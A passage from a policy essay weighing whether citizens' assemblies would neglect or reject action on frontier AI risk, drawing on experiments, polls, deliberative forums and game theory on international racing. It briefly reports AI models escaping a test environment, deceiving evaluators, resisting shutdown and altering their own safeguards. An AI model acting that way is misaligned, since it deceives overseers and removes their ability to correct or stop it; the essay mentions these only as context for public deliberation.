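In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), the University of Zurich political scientists Hoes and Gilardi tested whether reading about one kind of AI risk distracts people from another. Three groups of participants each read five news headlines with their opening lines, which ChatGPT had rewritten from real stories in the style of the New York Times. One group read about AI as a threat to human existence, another about its present dangers to society, and the third about its benefits. A control group read no headlines. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes and, in the later studies, how likely each outcome was within ten years and how much it would matter.

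The three experiments ran between February and June 2024 with 10,800 participants. The first had 3,000 Americans, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans. All came from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, and the samples were balanced for gender and ideology. Hoes and Gilardi registered their hypotheses in advance, which makes it harder to pick out favourable results afterwards.

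Reading headlines about existential threats from AI raised people's ratings of its capacity to cause them, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third, but did not consistently lower concern about present harms. In the first experiment, ratings of AI's capacity to cause present harms rose by 0.18 points. In the second, the headlines lowered the perceived impact of present harms by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale, though this narrowly missed statistical significance after correction for the number of hypotheses. There was no such drop in the larger third experiment. Participants also thought AI was more capable of causing present harms than existential ones, and more likely to do so.

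These results weaken the complaint that talk of extinction distracts people from bias and job losses. Testing premise 2 requires evidence on whether, conversely, talk of bias and job losses distracts people from extinction. Some participants in the experiments read only about present dangers, and their responses could provide such evidence. Hoes and Gilardi plot that group's ratings of existential risk but do not discuss the effect in the article. Their data are public, so another researcher could compare the group with the control group. Even then, reading five headlines is a much weaker influence than spending several days in an assembly.

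*More evidence x risk amplifies action against current AI*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, reports a very small survey that tested whether thinking about AI bias reduces concern about AI safety, and the reverse. The 82 respondents answered questions about the two topics in different orders. Those who thought about bias first showed no less concern about safety, measured by its importance, support for policy and support for research funding. Thinking about safety first did not reduce concern about bias either. People who worried more about one also tended to worry more about the other, with a correlation of 0.28. A sample of 82 could easily miss a moderate effect, and nobody seems to have published a larger test of the direction that premise 2 depends on.

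In psychology, the "finite pool of worry" hypothesis holds that people have limited emotional resources for worrying, so a new threat reduces their concern about older ones. If that is right, a public newly alarmed about jobs would worry less about losing control of AI. Some evidence from the 2008 recession supported the hypothesis, since concern about climate change fell as economic worries grew.

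COVID-19 provided a harder test. Evensen, Whitmarsh and colleagues (2021), in *Effect of “finite pool of worry” and COVID-19 on UK climate change*, surveyed the same 1,858 UK residents in April 2019 and June 2020. Of their four measures of how serious people thought climate change was, three did not change significantly and the fourth fell by only 0.10 points on a five-point scale. Over roughly the same period, the share of UK tweets containing the word "climate" fell by more than half, from 0.145% to 0.064%. Sisco, Constantino and colleagues (2023), in *Examining evidence for the Finite Pool of Worry*, found that as people in the United States, Italy and China paid more attention to the pandemic, they paid less to climate change but did not worry about it less.

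Other findings are less reassuring. *Climate Anxiety in Perspective*, a review of research on young people, cites studies in which worry about climate change fell during the pandemic or during armed conflicts. Worry about losing control of an AI system might be even easier to displace. Evensen and colleagues suggest that climate change has become a "permanent member" of many people's pool of worries after years of familiarity, and few people have spent years thinking about losing control of AI.

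CU Boulder's *Waning attention climate change amid pandemic could have lasting effects* (2020) describes research in which directing people's attention to an environmental risk, even briefly, made it seem more frightening and more worth tackling. If the same is true of AI, assembly members who spend four days on jobs and copyright would leave thinking those subjects more urgent. Frontier risk could then become a lower priority for them even if they were as worried about it as before.

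### Time, money and staff

Parliaments have limited time, whatever the public worries about. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a research review, notes that the Zurich experiments do not settle what happens to institutional agendas, funding and regulatory attention. Premise 2 is mostly about these institutional effects, for which there is little evidence.

The argument that these concerns displace frontier risk depends on total spending staying roughly fixed. Suppose a government spends £10 million a year on AI regulation, including £2 million on frontier systems. An assembly puts jobs, bias and privacy first, and the minister cuts the frontier share from a fifth to a tenth. If the budget stays at £10 million, the frontier team's funding falls to £1 million. If the assembly's report creates enough interest to double the budget, the team still gets £2 million,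 and with any larger increase it gets more.

Total concern about AI might well grow, because AI ranks low among public concerns. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) draws on surveys of about 2,000 people in each of five countries, where respondents ranked the use of AI below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment. A minister who ignores frontier risk may be busy with issues unrelated to AI, such as hospitals. A citizens' report about AI and jobs could then help by getting AI onto the agenda.

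Trippenbach and colleagues want governments to reduce catastrophic AI risk, and they recommend pursuing this indirectly, through campaigns on everyday concerns. They argue that such campaigns would create demand for rules that also reduce the larger risks. They tested 18 messages on 1,063 Americans, who repeatedly chose the most and least persuasive out of four. Messages about jobs did best on average, messages about children also did well, and messages about existential risk did worst. These results support the claim that everyday concerns are more persuasive, but they can't show that people motivated by fear for their jobs would go on to demand controls on frontier systems.

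There is some evidence that people can connect concerns such as jobs to frontier risk if somebody shows them how. *AI message testing August 2026* (2026), by the consultancy Engagious, reports on focus groups of liberal and conservative men and women. A message worked with all of them when it began with jobs, data centres and harm to children, moved on to an OpenAI model that had escaped its test environment, and ended with catastrophe. An assembly that hears no witness on frontier risk would probably not get past the concerns that the message began with.

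Frontier risk has lost a place on the political agenda before. Transformer's *Doing AI safety policy when governments aren’t interested* contrasts the UK's AI Safety Summit of November 2023 with its successor in Paris in early 2025, which organisers renamed the AI Action Summit and where US vice president JD Vance said, "I'm not here to talk about AI safety." It lists changes of government, competing priorities and a growing sense of competition over AI progress as possible explanations for the shift. Competing priorities could include almost anything, but nothing in the account suggests that ministers dropped safety because voters cared too much about bias or privacy.

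Time may still be scarcer than money. *The current bottleneck is political will, not research*, an essay by a safety advocate, describes the present as a brief period of attention in which policymakers are "still worried about the wrong risks". If the period is brief, a bill on hiring software could take the only parliamentary slot before governments lose interest, and a bigger budget three years later would come too late. This is the strongest argument for premise 2, although it depends on a forecast of how long political interest will last.

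Institutions may also neglect both present harms and existential risks. Lahlou (2025) argues in *Mitigating Societal Cognitive Overload in the Age of AI* that institutions handle both worse when they are swamped by information and complexity. He offers no data of his own, but a ministry that receives 20 proposals on five subjects might act on very few of them, and adding another on frontier risk would not fix that.

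### What common recommendations would do for frontier safety

Some measures that citizens ask for would reduce frontier risk even if they never mention that risk. The placements below are judgements about how each measure would work, since nobody has measured the effects.

| Recommendation | Likely effect on frontier safety | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Independent audits | Helpful, if they cover dangerous capabilities | Outsiders gain access to developers' systems |
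| Limits on AI autonomy | Helpful | People keep the ability to stop or reverse an action |
| Incident reporting | Helpful | Regulators learn about failures before larger ones occur |
| Copyright rules and labels for human work | Neutral | They settle payment and tell buyers what they are getting |
| Retraining and unemployment insurance | Neutral | They help workers without changing what developers build |
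| Public money to speed up AI development | Harmful | More capable systems arrive sooner, with less time for testing |

Whether a limit on AI autonomy reduces frontier risk depends on which systems it covers. Requiring a person to approve each loan refusal gives a bank's customers some protection, but it does not affect an AI agent that writes code inside a frontier laboratory. A rule that stopped such an agent from altering its own safeguards without human approval would directly address the risk of losing control. The Swiss preamble's call for limits is broad enough to include either rule.

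Incident reporting would let a regulator notice that systems from several companies had bypassed restrictions in similar ways, a pattern no single company could see. But reports arrive after something has gone wrong, so they would be of little use against a first failure too large to recover from.

The neutral measures could have small side effects. Authors who refuse to let developers use their work might slightly slow the training of new models, and generous retraining might make voters more willing to accept rapid automation. Neither measure gives a government a way to find or stop a dangerous system.

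The effect of public funding is harder to judge because it depends on what the money pays for. A subsidy for building the most capable model as fast as possible would add to the pressure on rival developers to cut corners on safety. The Swiss request for university research funding is less concerning, since some of that money could pay for safety research.

A remedy for one concern sometimes worsens another. A strict duty to delete chatbot conversations would protect users' privacy but make it harder for a developer to notice a user collecting instructions for a weapon over several weeks. A commenter on *More evidence x risk amplifies action against current AI* gives two further examples. To reduce racing, some analysts of existential risk have wanted only a few companies to develop advanced AI, which would concentrate power in those companies. A government that took extinction seriously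 might also restrict civil liberties in ways that people worried about surveillance would never accept.

Audits are the hardest measure to classify, because the word can refer to very different tests. Suppose an auditor checks an AI tool that screens job applications. She submits 1,000 pairs of applications, identical except for the applicant's sex, and the tool shortlists 300 of the men and 210 of the women. She reports the gap, and the developer adjusts the tool until it treats both groups alike.

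That audit didn't test whether the model behind the tool can find security flaws in a power company's software, and a model that treats every applicant fairly could still be able to help with a serious attack. To measure that ability, testers would have to set the model that task, give it suitable tools and many attempts, and try to get past its safeguards, ideally before the developer released it.

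The two tests also lead to different decisions. A developer can usually correct a biased product and keep selling it, but a dangerous capability may be a reason to stop a release. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) makes a similar distinction about misinformation, which arises from such basic abilities that finding it may not justify a halt. A law written for bias might therefore let regulators order a correction but not hold a model back. The law would still give a country trained inspectors and a legal right of access, and adding a second test to an existing regime is easier than creating one.

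### How sharp the line is between ordinary and catastrophic risks

Premise 2 assumes that citizens who choose jobs or disinformation have chosen lesser risks. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, published in June 2026, Saeri, Graham and colleagues asked 272 experts in 37 countries about 24 AI risks. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see one another's ratings and reasons, and can then revise their own. Over three rounds in late 2025, each expert divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm that a risk might cause over the following five years. The top level, "catastrophic", meant more than a million deaths or $100 billion in financial losses, or comparable damage to things like democracy and privacy.

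The experts estimated that 18 of the 24 risks each had at least a 10% chance of catastrophe if governments and companies took no new measures. The estimate was 21.5% for dangerous capabilities and 21.0% for weapons and cyberattacks. False information, which sounds like an ordinary harm, was at 12.8% and ranked among the five most severe risks. Competition between developers was also in the top five, which supports treating subsidies for faster development as harmful.

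If governments and companies make practical, cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks, the estimated chance of catastrophe is 11% from inequality and unemployment and 9% from AI systems that pursue goals in conflict with people's. The gap is too small to rank the two risks, but these figures don't support the view that citizens who put work first have neglected a large danger for a small one.

These results depend heavily on how "catastrophic" is defined. A loss of $100 billion is less than a thousandth of the world's annual economic output, so a wave of unemployment could pass that threshold without threatening anyone's survival. The same level includes an existential threat to humanity. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that the different kinds of harm may not be equivalent. They also note that forecasting tournaments with a much higher threshold, such as 800 million deaths, produced estimates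 of 0.01% to 0.35% by 2030. The experts rated only risks within their own expertise, and people who volunteer for such surveys may be more worried than their colleagues.

The study therefore makes the distinction between everyday harms and catastrophes less clear, but it provides little evidence about extinction. An advocate whose main concern is extinction can accept all its figures and still think that jobs are a lower priority.

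Even so, the experts' priorities were mixed. When they could name up to three risks that worried them most, only 26.8% named weapons and cyberattacks, the most common choice. Disinformation and influence (22.1%) ranked just above dangerous capabilities (21.6%). If an assembly of specialists had been limited to a few issues, its list might have disappointed safety advocates too.

*Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) argues that present AI systems could also contribute indirectly to existential risk by affecting risks from other sources. For example, a convincing deepfake could make a nuclear crisis worse. Rules against deepfakes would then reduce existential risk slightly, even if their supporters only wanted to stop scams.

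### Whether such a ranking is a failure

Many people would welcome a list that puts present harms first. *Big bang, low bar*, an article about how societies assess extreme risks, quotes a *Nature* editorial that called "fearmongering narratives about existential risks" unconstructive and wanted serious discussion of actual risks. A critic with this view has good reason to welcome the Swiss assembly's work. Biased decisions and scams have identifiable victims, and a government can check whether a remedy has helped them, while nobody can check in the same way whether a policy has lowered the chance of extinction.

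Other critics are closer to the safety advocates than this suggests. AlgorithmWatch, an organisation that concentrates on AI's present and near-term effects, takes long-term risks seriously. It objects that superintelligence receives outsized attention while highly capable models already need urgent governance. People worried about frontier risk also want those models governed, so the two groups could support some of the same laws for different reasons.

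Each camp has accused the other of drawing attention away from its concerns. The Zurich experiments are evidence against the critics' version of that charge, and an advocate who cites them should be slow to make the reverse charge without an experiment of comparable size. The advocates have a stronger argument about what laws cover. A company could comply fully with Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination and still train a model that could help somebody make a pathogen. Politicians could then truthfully say that they had regulated AI, and might feel little need to do so again. Premise 2 is therefore more convincing about narrow laws that governments present as comprehensive than about citizens who name jobs as their first concern.

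Hélène Landemore thinks starting from fear is a mistake. In her August 2026 essay *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*, she calls "doomism" and anxiety about competitiveness "terrible organizing principles". She argues that people respond to a positive story they helped write about what AI is for in their work, their children's lives and their towns. She would ask the public what they want AI to do for them, what it should never be allowed to do, and who should govern it.

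Her plan has three stages. AI companies would first use their chatbots to consult hundreds of millions of people within months. Participants would then deliberate with one another online. Finally, national and local assemblies would feed their conclusions into a global one. She accepts that the first stage would be unrepresentative and that the models would add their own biases, so she wants the slower stages to correct these problems.

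Landemore writes that world leaders need to protect people from extinction risk, but she objects to making it the reason for people to take part. The American message test partly supports her, since messages about existential risk did worst. But messages about jobs and children did better when they stressed danger, so the test gives little support to her preference for a positive story.

Her second question would allow answers that bear on frontier risk without anyone having to rank that risk. Someone who answers that AI should never make a decision people can't reverse is asking for a limit that matters a great deal for frontier systems, even if they have a decision about their pension in mind.

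## How an assembly might decide on a pause or on extinction risk

Premise 3 is that an assembly asked directly about frontier risk may reject a pause or dismiss extinction risk. The best test would be a vote by randomly selected people who had heard both sides. The Swiss members made no proposal about a pause, and the Stanford polls, the Brussels jury and the Korean plan all dealt with other questions. An assembly elsewhere may have voted on a pause without attracting much notice, but for now the evidence is indirect. It comes from deliberations on other questions and from opinion polls about a pause, whose respondents were not given time to deliberate.

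### Slow, pause or ban

In late September 2026, the Associated Press and NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, polled 2,140 American adults from NORC's randomly sampled panel. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 64% thought AI in the United States was developing too quickly and 8% thought too slowly. The share answering "too quickly" was 76% among Democrats and 54% among Republicans. The question was only about pace, so someone could answer "too quickly" because schools can't keep up with chatbots, yet have no view on what governments should do about frontier laboratories.

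Public opinion on the pace of AI looks fairly stable. In February, seven months before the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI called for a slower pace, 63% of Americans already said AI was advancing too quickly (Pew Research Center, *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly*, 2026).

Polls that mention a policy get more varied answers. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, published on 18 September 2026, found that Americans want to slow AI development but not stop it, and that most worry AI models will act on their own to harm people. An assembly with the same views would disappoint an advocate of a pause, even though it did not doubt the danger.

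Yet a poll from the same month found that a large majority supported a bill that includes a pause. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar had just announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. It would permanently ban superintelligent AI and pause advanced AI development until a federal regulator had set safety rules, according to the Office of Senator Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*. Data for Progress, a progressive polling firm, asked more than 1,300 likely voters about the proposal. Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause* (2026) reports that 68% supported it, including 63% of Republicans, and 25% opposed it. Because the proposal combined a pause with a permanent ban, the poll doesn't show how popular either would be alone.

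The Future of Life Institute (2025), which organised a 2023 open letter calling for a pause, asked about a pause separately. Just under two-thirds of American adults supported an immediate pause until developers prove that advanced AI is safe, and nearly three-quarters supported slow, heavily regulated development. At least a third must therefore have supported both. Many people seem to like any policy that sounds more careful than the present one, and a poll doesn't show which of these policies they prefer unless it makes them choose.

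*The AI Safety Majority* (2026), from the American polling group AI Policy Institute, reports a June 2026 survey that asked 1,007 likely voters to choose between pairs of policies. The respondents came from online panels that people join voluntarily. One policy would bar systems more powerful than today's until research proved them safe. The institute calls this a ban, but it is really a pause, because it would end once that condition was met. Respondents preferred it to no regulation by 63% to 17%. When the alternative was mandatory safety and security standards, 66% chose the standards and only 21% chose the pause.

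| Proposal | Alternative | For | Against | Poll |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pause, plus a permanent ban on superintelligence | None offered | 68% | 25% | Data for Progress |
| No smarter-than-human AI until companies can show control | None offered | 82% | 8% | AI Policy Institute |
| Bar on systems more powerful than today's | No regulation | 63% | 17% | AI Policy Institute |
| Bar on systems more powerful than today's | Mandatory standards | 21% | 66% | AI Policy Institute |

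The 82% figure comes from asking people whether they agreed with a single statement. Survey respondents tend to agree with a reasonable-sounding statement when they aren't offered an alternative. A journalist could therefore use the same survey to report that support for something like a pause was 82%, 63% or 21%.

The institute saw the same pattern with data centres. Support for a ban on local data centres was 57% when the alternative was to allow them without AI rules, but 38% when the alternative included safeguards, even though the wording of the ban was the same. The institute thinks people supported the bar on powerful AI more because they didn't want to leave AI unregulated than because they wanted to prohibit it.

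As a group, these voters preferred standards to a temporary bar, and a temporary bar to no regulation. An assembly with the same preferences would approve a pause if the only alternative were no regulation, but reject it if strict standards were also an option. Assembly members usually draft their own proposals, so somebody would almost certainly suggest standards. An assembly could well reject a pause, then, even if its members wanted much tighter control of frontier developers.

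### What deliberation has done to opinions of AI

The people in these polls had not spent days with experts. In several deliberations on AI that measured the effect of doing so, participants tended to become more favourable to the technology.

In Norway, Sveinung Arnesen and four colleagues ran a deliberative poll on using AI to help make public decisions about the reallocation of refugees, a welfare-to-work programme and parole. Stanford CDDRL reports that participants were more supportive overall of using AI in these decisions after learning more about the cases. Closer study might have put people off, because these are hard cases for AI. A bad parole decision, for example, can keep someone in prison or release someone dangerous.

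The Norwegian researchers also had a control group, which matters because opinions can change for reasons unrelated to the event. Suppose support for using AI in parole decisions rises from 50% to 60% among participants and from 50% to 54% among non-participants in a control group. Something else, such as news coverage, probably caused about four points of the participants' rise, so the estimated effect of taking part is six points.

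Stanford and Meta's forum on generative AI was larger, bringing together 1,545 people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States, with a separate control group in each country. Participants met by video in 166 groups of about ten and put questions to panels of competing experts. They discussed topics such as whether chatbots should remember past conversations, how human-like they should be, and whether people should be able to use them for romantic relationships. Stanford CDDRL reports that participants' views of AI's impact became more positive, especially among those who had not been familiar with AI. The attitudes of people who used AI and people who didn't also moved closer together.

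After four days, the Swiss assembly members also had a somewhat more favourable view of AI. But 39 exit questionnaires are too few to measure a small shift precisely, and the assembly's host had supplied the main expert.

Advocates of a pause might find this pattern worrying. Arnesen and colleagues relate their result to earlier studies in which people who knew more about AI also supported it more. If learning about AI generally makes people favour it, a long learning phase could weaken support for a pause. A lottery would also bring in many people who know little about AI, and in the Meta forum the opinions of such people improved most.

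But what participants learned matters. The Norwegians learned about particular uses of AI in government, and Meta's participants learned about chatbots. Assembly members who spent two days learning about tests in which models deceived their evaluators or resisted shutdown might well become more worried, though nobody appears to have measured this in an assembly. Deliberation can also increase support for demanding policies, as it did for net zero in the American climate poll of 2021.

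### Liking AI and wanting limits on it

People can come to view AI more favourably and still support limits on frontier systems. The Swiss members did come to view it more favourably, yet in their preamble they asked for limits on how far AI systems can make decisions on their own. They had judged a technology that most people use for translation or search, and they could welcome those uses while objecting to systems that nobody can switch off.

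Safeguards can also make people comfortable with AI. In Stanford's 2025 deliberation on AI agents, participants became more open to riskier uses when they could approve an agent's actions beforehand. Someone who accepts an AI agent on those terms has no obvious reason to oppose a similar rule for frontier laboratories.

Age differences in the AI Policy Institute's survey show a similar pattern. Voters aged 18 to 34 were the least worried group. 41% of them were more concerned than excited about AI, compared with 73% of those aged 65 and over. Even so, 74% of the younger group wanted a guaranteed off switch for the most powerful systems, and 77% wanted Congress to address the risk of losing control. Support for regulation was somewhat weaker in this more enthusiastic group, though. Only 50% preferred compulsory government review of the most capable models to voluntary review, compared with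 65% of all voters.

The deliberations therefore offer little evidence that an assembly would oppose limits on frontier AI. They offer more evidence for the narrower worry that members would come to value what AI can do for them, and would then see losing future systems as a real drawback of a pause.

### Enforcement and lost benefits

Members who took frontier risk seriously would still hear strong arguments against a pause. One is that no government could enforce it. A halt to training more capable systems would need a definition of "more capable". Developers can also improve a system after training, such as by giving it better tools or more computing time for each answer. Inspectors would need to know where large training runs were happening, including inside military and intelligence agencies.

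Advocates have at least a partial answer, because training a frontier system takes a great deal of specialised computing hardware, which is easier to track than software. AI Policy Institute describes proposals to control access to this hardware through licences and hardware attestation, which lets a chip prove its identity or what it is running. Such controls might catch a company with a giant data centre but miss a group that found a much more efficient way to train. Assembly members with no technical background could not work out how much the controls would miss, and would probably have to rely on the witness they found more credible.

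Members would also want to know when a pause would end. A pause "until it is safe" leaves open who decides that and what evidence would be enough. A member who feared that an open-ended pause would become permanent might vote against it but accept a fixed term of a year. Another might think a fixed term pointless, because developers could wait it out and resume with the same methods.

The benefits lost to a delay would probably influence members a lot, because they are easy to describe. According to the institute's summary of the debate, sceptics of regulation argue that AI is speeding up drug discovery, giving more people access to legal and medical expertise, and letting small businesses work at a scale that used to require a large firm. An assembly might include someone with an incurable illness, and other members would find it uncomfortable to vote for a delay in front of that person.

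A pause on more capable systems would leave existing ones in use, so doctors could keep their current tools and researchers could keep looking for drugs with them. But a two-year pause might cause a delay of up to two years in discoveries that only better systems could make. Whether the pause is worth that delay depends on how likely a catastrophe is and on whether developers would use the time to make their systems safer. A witness who thinks two years of safety research would achieve little has a good argument against a pause, even if the danger is great.

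People seem to rate control of AI above innovation as a priority for government. According to *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026), the Associated Press's own account of the September poll, about eight in ten adults call it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. About half say the same of promoting technological innovation. But these respondents didn't have to give up any innovation to get more control, and assembly members considering a pause would have to.

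### Whether rivals would pull ahead

The other main argument is that a country that paused would fall behind one that didn't. President Trump has opposed a slowdown because he thinks China would gain an advantage. In the September poll, slightly under half of adults thought competing with China was a highly important aim for AI policy, and Republicans were more likely than Democrats to think so. The aim ranked low among the several in the poll, but that doesn't show how people would react if a witness told them that a pause would give China the lead.

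Two other polls suggest that wording makes a large difference. Balara (2025), in *Voters say go slow on AI development*, reports that eight in ten registered voters preferred a careful approach that manages the risks, and two in ten preferred rapid progress to stay ahead of countries like China. Napolitan News Service (2026) asked 1,000 registered voters whether the bigger danger was letting companies develop AI with limited regulation or imposing strict regulation that might allow a country like China to lead. Limited regulation was the bigger danger for 43% and strict regulation for 33%, while 23% were not sure. The cautious option led by 60 points in the first poll, which mentioned China only as a reason for rapid progress, and by ten in the second, which presented Chinese leadership as a possible result of strict regulation. An opponent of a pause would certainly mention that possibility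 to an assembly.

The Program for Public Consultation's *Majorities of Republicans and Democrats Overwhelmingly Favor the Government Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025) comes closer to what an assembly does. Researchers at the University of Maryland gave 1,202 adults a briefing and arguments for and against each proposal, after experts from both sides had checked the material. One proposal was for the United States to seek a treaty banning lethal autonomous weapons, which can fire on targets without human control. One argument against it was that limits on America and its allies could give enemies an advantage. Between 60% and 64% of participants found the opposing arguments convincing, while 74% to 81% found the supporting ones convincing. In the end, 74% supported the treaty.

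Respondents could thus take the argument about rivals seriously without being persuaded by it. Unlike assembly members, they read the arguments alone and could not question anyone. They were also considering a treaty meant to bind other countries, with an international agency to enforce it. The argument about rivals would have applied much more strongly to a proposal that one country stop alone.

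Landemore and Audrey Tang, Taiwan's cyber ambassador, address that difference in their September 2026 essay. They describe two races, one between companies and one between the American and Chinese governments. American companies and officials argue against binding rules by saying that China would win, so the race between governments gives companies an excuse to continue theirs. Landemore and Tang think both races resemble a stag hunt in game theory. Hunters can catch a stag if they all hold their positions, but each can also leave to catch a hare, a smaller but certain meal. If anyone leaves, the stag escapes, so a hunter will stay if he trusts the others to stay too.

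The invented scores below show what this would mean for one of two rival countries. Higher scores are better for that country.

| This country's choice | Rival slows | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Slow down | 5 | 0 |
| Keep racing | 3 | 2 |

If the country thinks its rival will slow down with probability *p*, slowing has an expected score of 5*p*. Racing has an expected score of 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or *p* + 2. Slowing is better when 5*p* is greater than *p* + 2, which means *p* is above one half. So each country has a self-interested reason to slow down if it thinks the other is more likely than not to do the same.

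A government might instead expect racing alone to be worth 6 rather than 3, because it thinks a lead would be decisive and not very dangerous. Racing then has an expected score of 4*p* + 2, which is greater than the 5*p* for slowing down at every value of *p*. The government would race even if it were certain that its rival would slow down. When both sides face this situation, it is a prisoner's dilemma, and assurance alone doesn't solve it.

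Landemore and Tang's argument therefore depends on how dangerous the two governments think a lead would be. They write that a temporary lead might ruin everyone, including the leader. A government that shares this fear has reason to want an agreement, and one that dismisses extinction risk may not. So an assembly that considered the race but not the danger would skip the question that determines what kind of race the two governments are in.

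Landemore and Tang say that governments that do want to slow down together need verification, and a witness all sides find credible, to be assured that the others are slowing down too. Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to give independent evaluators the same sort of access as employees. But the companies would engage these evaluators and set the risk thresholds themselves, which would not reassure a rival company, let alone a rival government. Landemore and Tang see a role here for their independent global assembly.

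The proposal addresses one weakness of a national assembly, whose members might want a slowdown but couldn't find out whether China would join. But ordinary citizens can't inspect a data centre, so they would still depend on technical evaluators. The US government would also have little trust in Chinese members it suspected of following official instructions, and the Chinese government might have similar suspicions about American members.

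A national assembly could avoid some of the problem by recommending a pause that takes effect only if other leading countries accept one too and inspectors can verify it. The autonomous weapons survey suggests that such a proposal could keep public support when people hear the argument about rivals. The AI Policy Institute found that 55% supported international coordination on AI and 26% opposed it, which was less support than for most of the domestic measures it tested. An international condition makes a pause easier to defend without guaranteeing it a majority.

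### A group that thought a pause unrealistic

Project Save the World, a peace group, held a small deliberation called the "AI Risk Inquiry" that discussed a pause. Its members studied and deliberated for five weeks, then agreed by consensus on the recommendations published in Peace Magazine's *Project Save the World's "AI Risk Inquiry" Final Recommendations* (2026). The members seem to have been people already interested in the subject, not a random sample, so their conclusions are weak evidence of how the general public would vote.

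The members' nine recommendations begin with the energy and water that data centres use, followed by unemployment. Human control of AI comes sixth. The members discussed at length whether developers know enough to keep AI under control, and drew on the views of Geoffrey Hinton, Stuart Russell and Yoshua Bengio, another prominent computer scientist who has warned about the danger. The group wrote that the world would ideally pause AI development until developers could build better goals into the basic design, but called this "unrealistic" for practical and economic reasons, because people were already using AI in important projects.

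The group accepted most of the case for a pause but doubted that one could happen. It asked instead for stricter global regulation, with agreed "red lines", monitoring, and penalties that the International Court of Justice might authorise. It did not apply the same test of realism to this alternative, which is at least as ambitious as a pause because governments would have to negotiate the limits, accept inspection and obey a court.

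Members of a randomly selected assembly could easily do the same. People intuitively sense how hard it would be to stop something already under way, but the difficulty of building a new international institution is less obvious. A witness who had worked on arms control might help by showing how countries have limited dangerous technologies before, or by explaining why the group's alternative would run into similar trouble.

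The inquiry also shows how much a single expert can influence its members. They disagreed about open weights, the practice of publishing a model's internal numbers so that anyone can run it. Some favoured this because it would spread control more widely. Others were convinced by Hinton's view that it could help individuals misuse dangerous viruses.

### Four verdicts

A headline such as "Citizens decline to back AI pause" could describe at least four conclusions, and they have very different consequences for policy.

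| Verdict | What members could still recommend |
|---|---|
| Extinction risk is unreal | Rules for present harms |
| It is real but remote | Monitoring, and a date to look at the subject again |
| It is real, but a pause is the wrong remedy | A slowdown, licences or compulsory safety tests |
| The assembly could not judge | More research, or a halt until developers prove safety |

Only the first verdict is a dismissal and only the third is a rejection, but opponents of a pause could quote all four in much the same way. Expert disagreement is relevant to each verdict in a different way, because experts disagree about whether AI could cause extinction, how soon it could happen, and what anyone should do about it.

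Members could reasonably call the risk unreal only if they were almost certain that the worried experts were wrong. Common Dreams reports that Evan Hubinger, who helps lead alignment research at Anthropic, has put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade above 10%. Suppose a member thinks there is a 75% chance that the sceptics are right and the risk is zero, and a 25% chance that Hubinger is right. That member should still put the risk at a quarter of Hubinger's figure, or at least 2.5%. Members would have good reason to give his estimate less weight, because people who choose to work on AI safety are unusually likely to believe in the danger, but not to ignore it.

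Polls also suggest that an assembly is unlikely to dismiss the subject. In an AI Policy Institute survey, 84% agreed that there is a serious risk of people losing control of increasingly powerful AI, and that Congress should make sure someone deals with it. The agree-or-disagree format probably raised that figure, and extinction is a narrower and more extreme claim than loss of control. Even so, members would have to move a long way from current American public opinion to treat the whole subject as science fiction.

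An assembly could more easily decide that the danger is real but remote. "Remote" can mean either unlikely or far in the future, so members might vote for the same sentence but mean different things by it. Hubinger has also said that the risk from present models is low. An assembly could quote that remark accurately and still mislead its readers if it left out his estimate for the next decade. Experts who disagree mainly about timing can agree that today's systems won't cause extinction, and a hurried drafter might record this as agreement that there is little to worry about. A verdict that the danger is remote could also go out of date quickly, because it depends on what developers build next.

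An assembly could reach the third verdict, that a pause is the wrong remedy, without disputing the danger. Two witnesses could give the same estimate of extinction risk but disagree about whether China would comply with a pause or whether a pause would produce safer systems. Their disagreement would be partly about diplomacy and economics, which an AI researcher may know no more about than other witnesses. It would also be partly about how much progress people should give up to reduce a danger, which assembly members are well placed to decide. The CBS poll, the forced choices about standards and the AI Risk Inquiry all suggest that an unfavourable result would most likely take this form.

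Members might instead decide that they could not judge. In the Napolitan poll, 23% were unsure whether limited regulation or falling behind China was the greater risk, and days of conflicting testimony could leave assembly members less certain than when they arrived. The choice of witnesses can add to this uncertainty, because a panel of one worried expert and one sceptic looks like an even split even if the wider profession divides nine to one. Members would need to hear the best case for each view and know how common it is among experts.

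Uncertainty could lead members to either side, depending on who they think has the burden of proof. Those who think a government should restrict a technology only after someone has shown it to be dangerous would let development continue, while those who think a company should show that its technology is safe before building it could support a pause on the same evidence. The Future of Life Institute put the burden on developers by asking about a pause "until safety is proven". A remit to decide whether the danger justified a pause would put it on the people who want one.

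## Past assemblies that went against the people who wanted them

Mini-publics on nuclear power, climate change and nanotechnology have disappointed campaigners and government leaders who called for them or paid for them. None of these cases involved AI, but they show what advocates do after an unwelcome result and what happens to their cause.

### Two half-built reactors in South Korea

Moon Jae-in won the South Korean presidency in 2017 on a promise to phase out nuclear power and halt construction of two reactors, Shin-Gori 5 and 6, near Busan. Builders had started work in June 2016. When the government suspended construction in the summer of 2017, Nuclear Engineering International reports, the project was 29.5% complete and had cost 1.6 trillion won, or about $1.4 billion.

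Moon's government set up a commission to hold a deliberative poll on whether to cancel the reactors, and Moon promised to respect the commission's recommendation. The commission invited 500 people, of whom 478 came to an orientation in September and 471 voted after a three-day meeting in October. Participants received a 70-page sourcebook by post, according to Participedia, an online encyclopaedia of public participation. The commission wrote the chapters on the process and on the science and history of nuclear power, and major stakeholders on each side wrote a chapter making their case.

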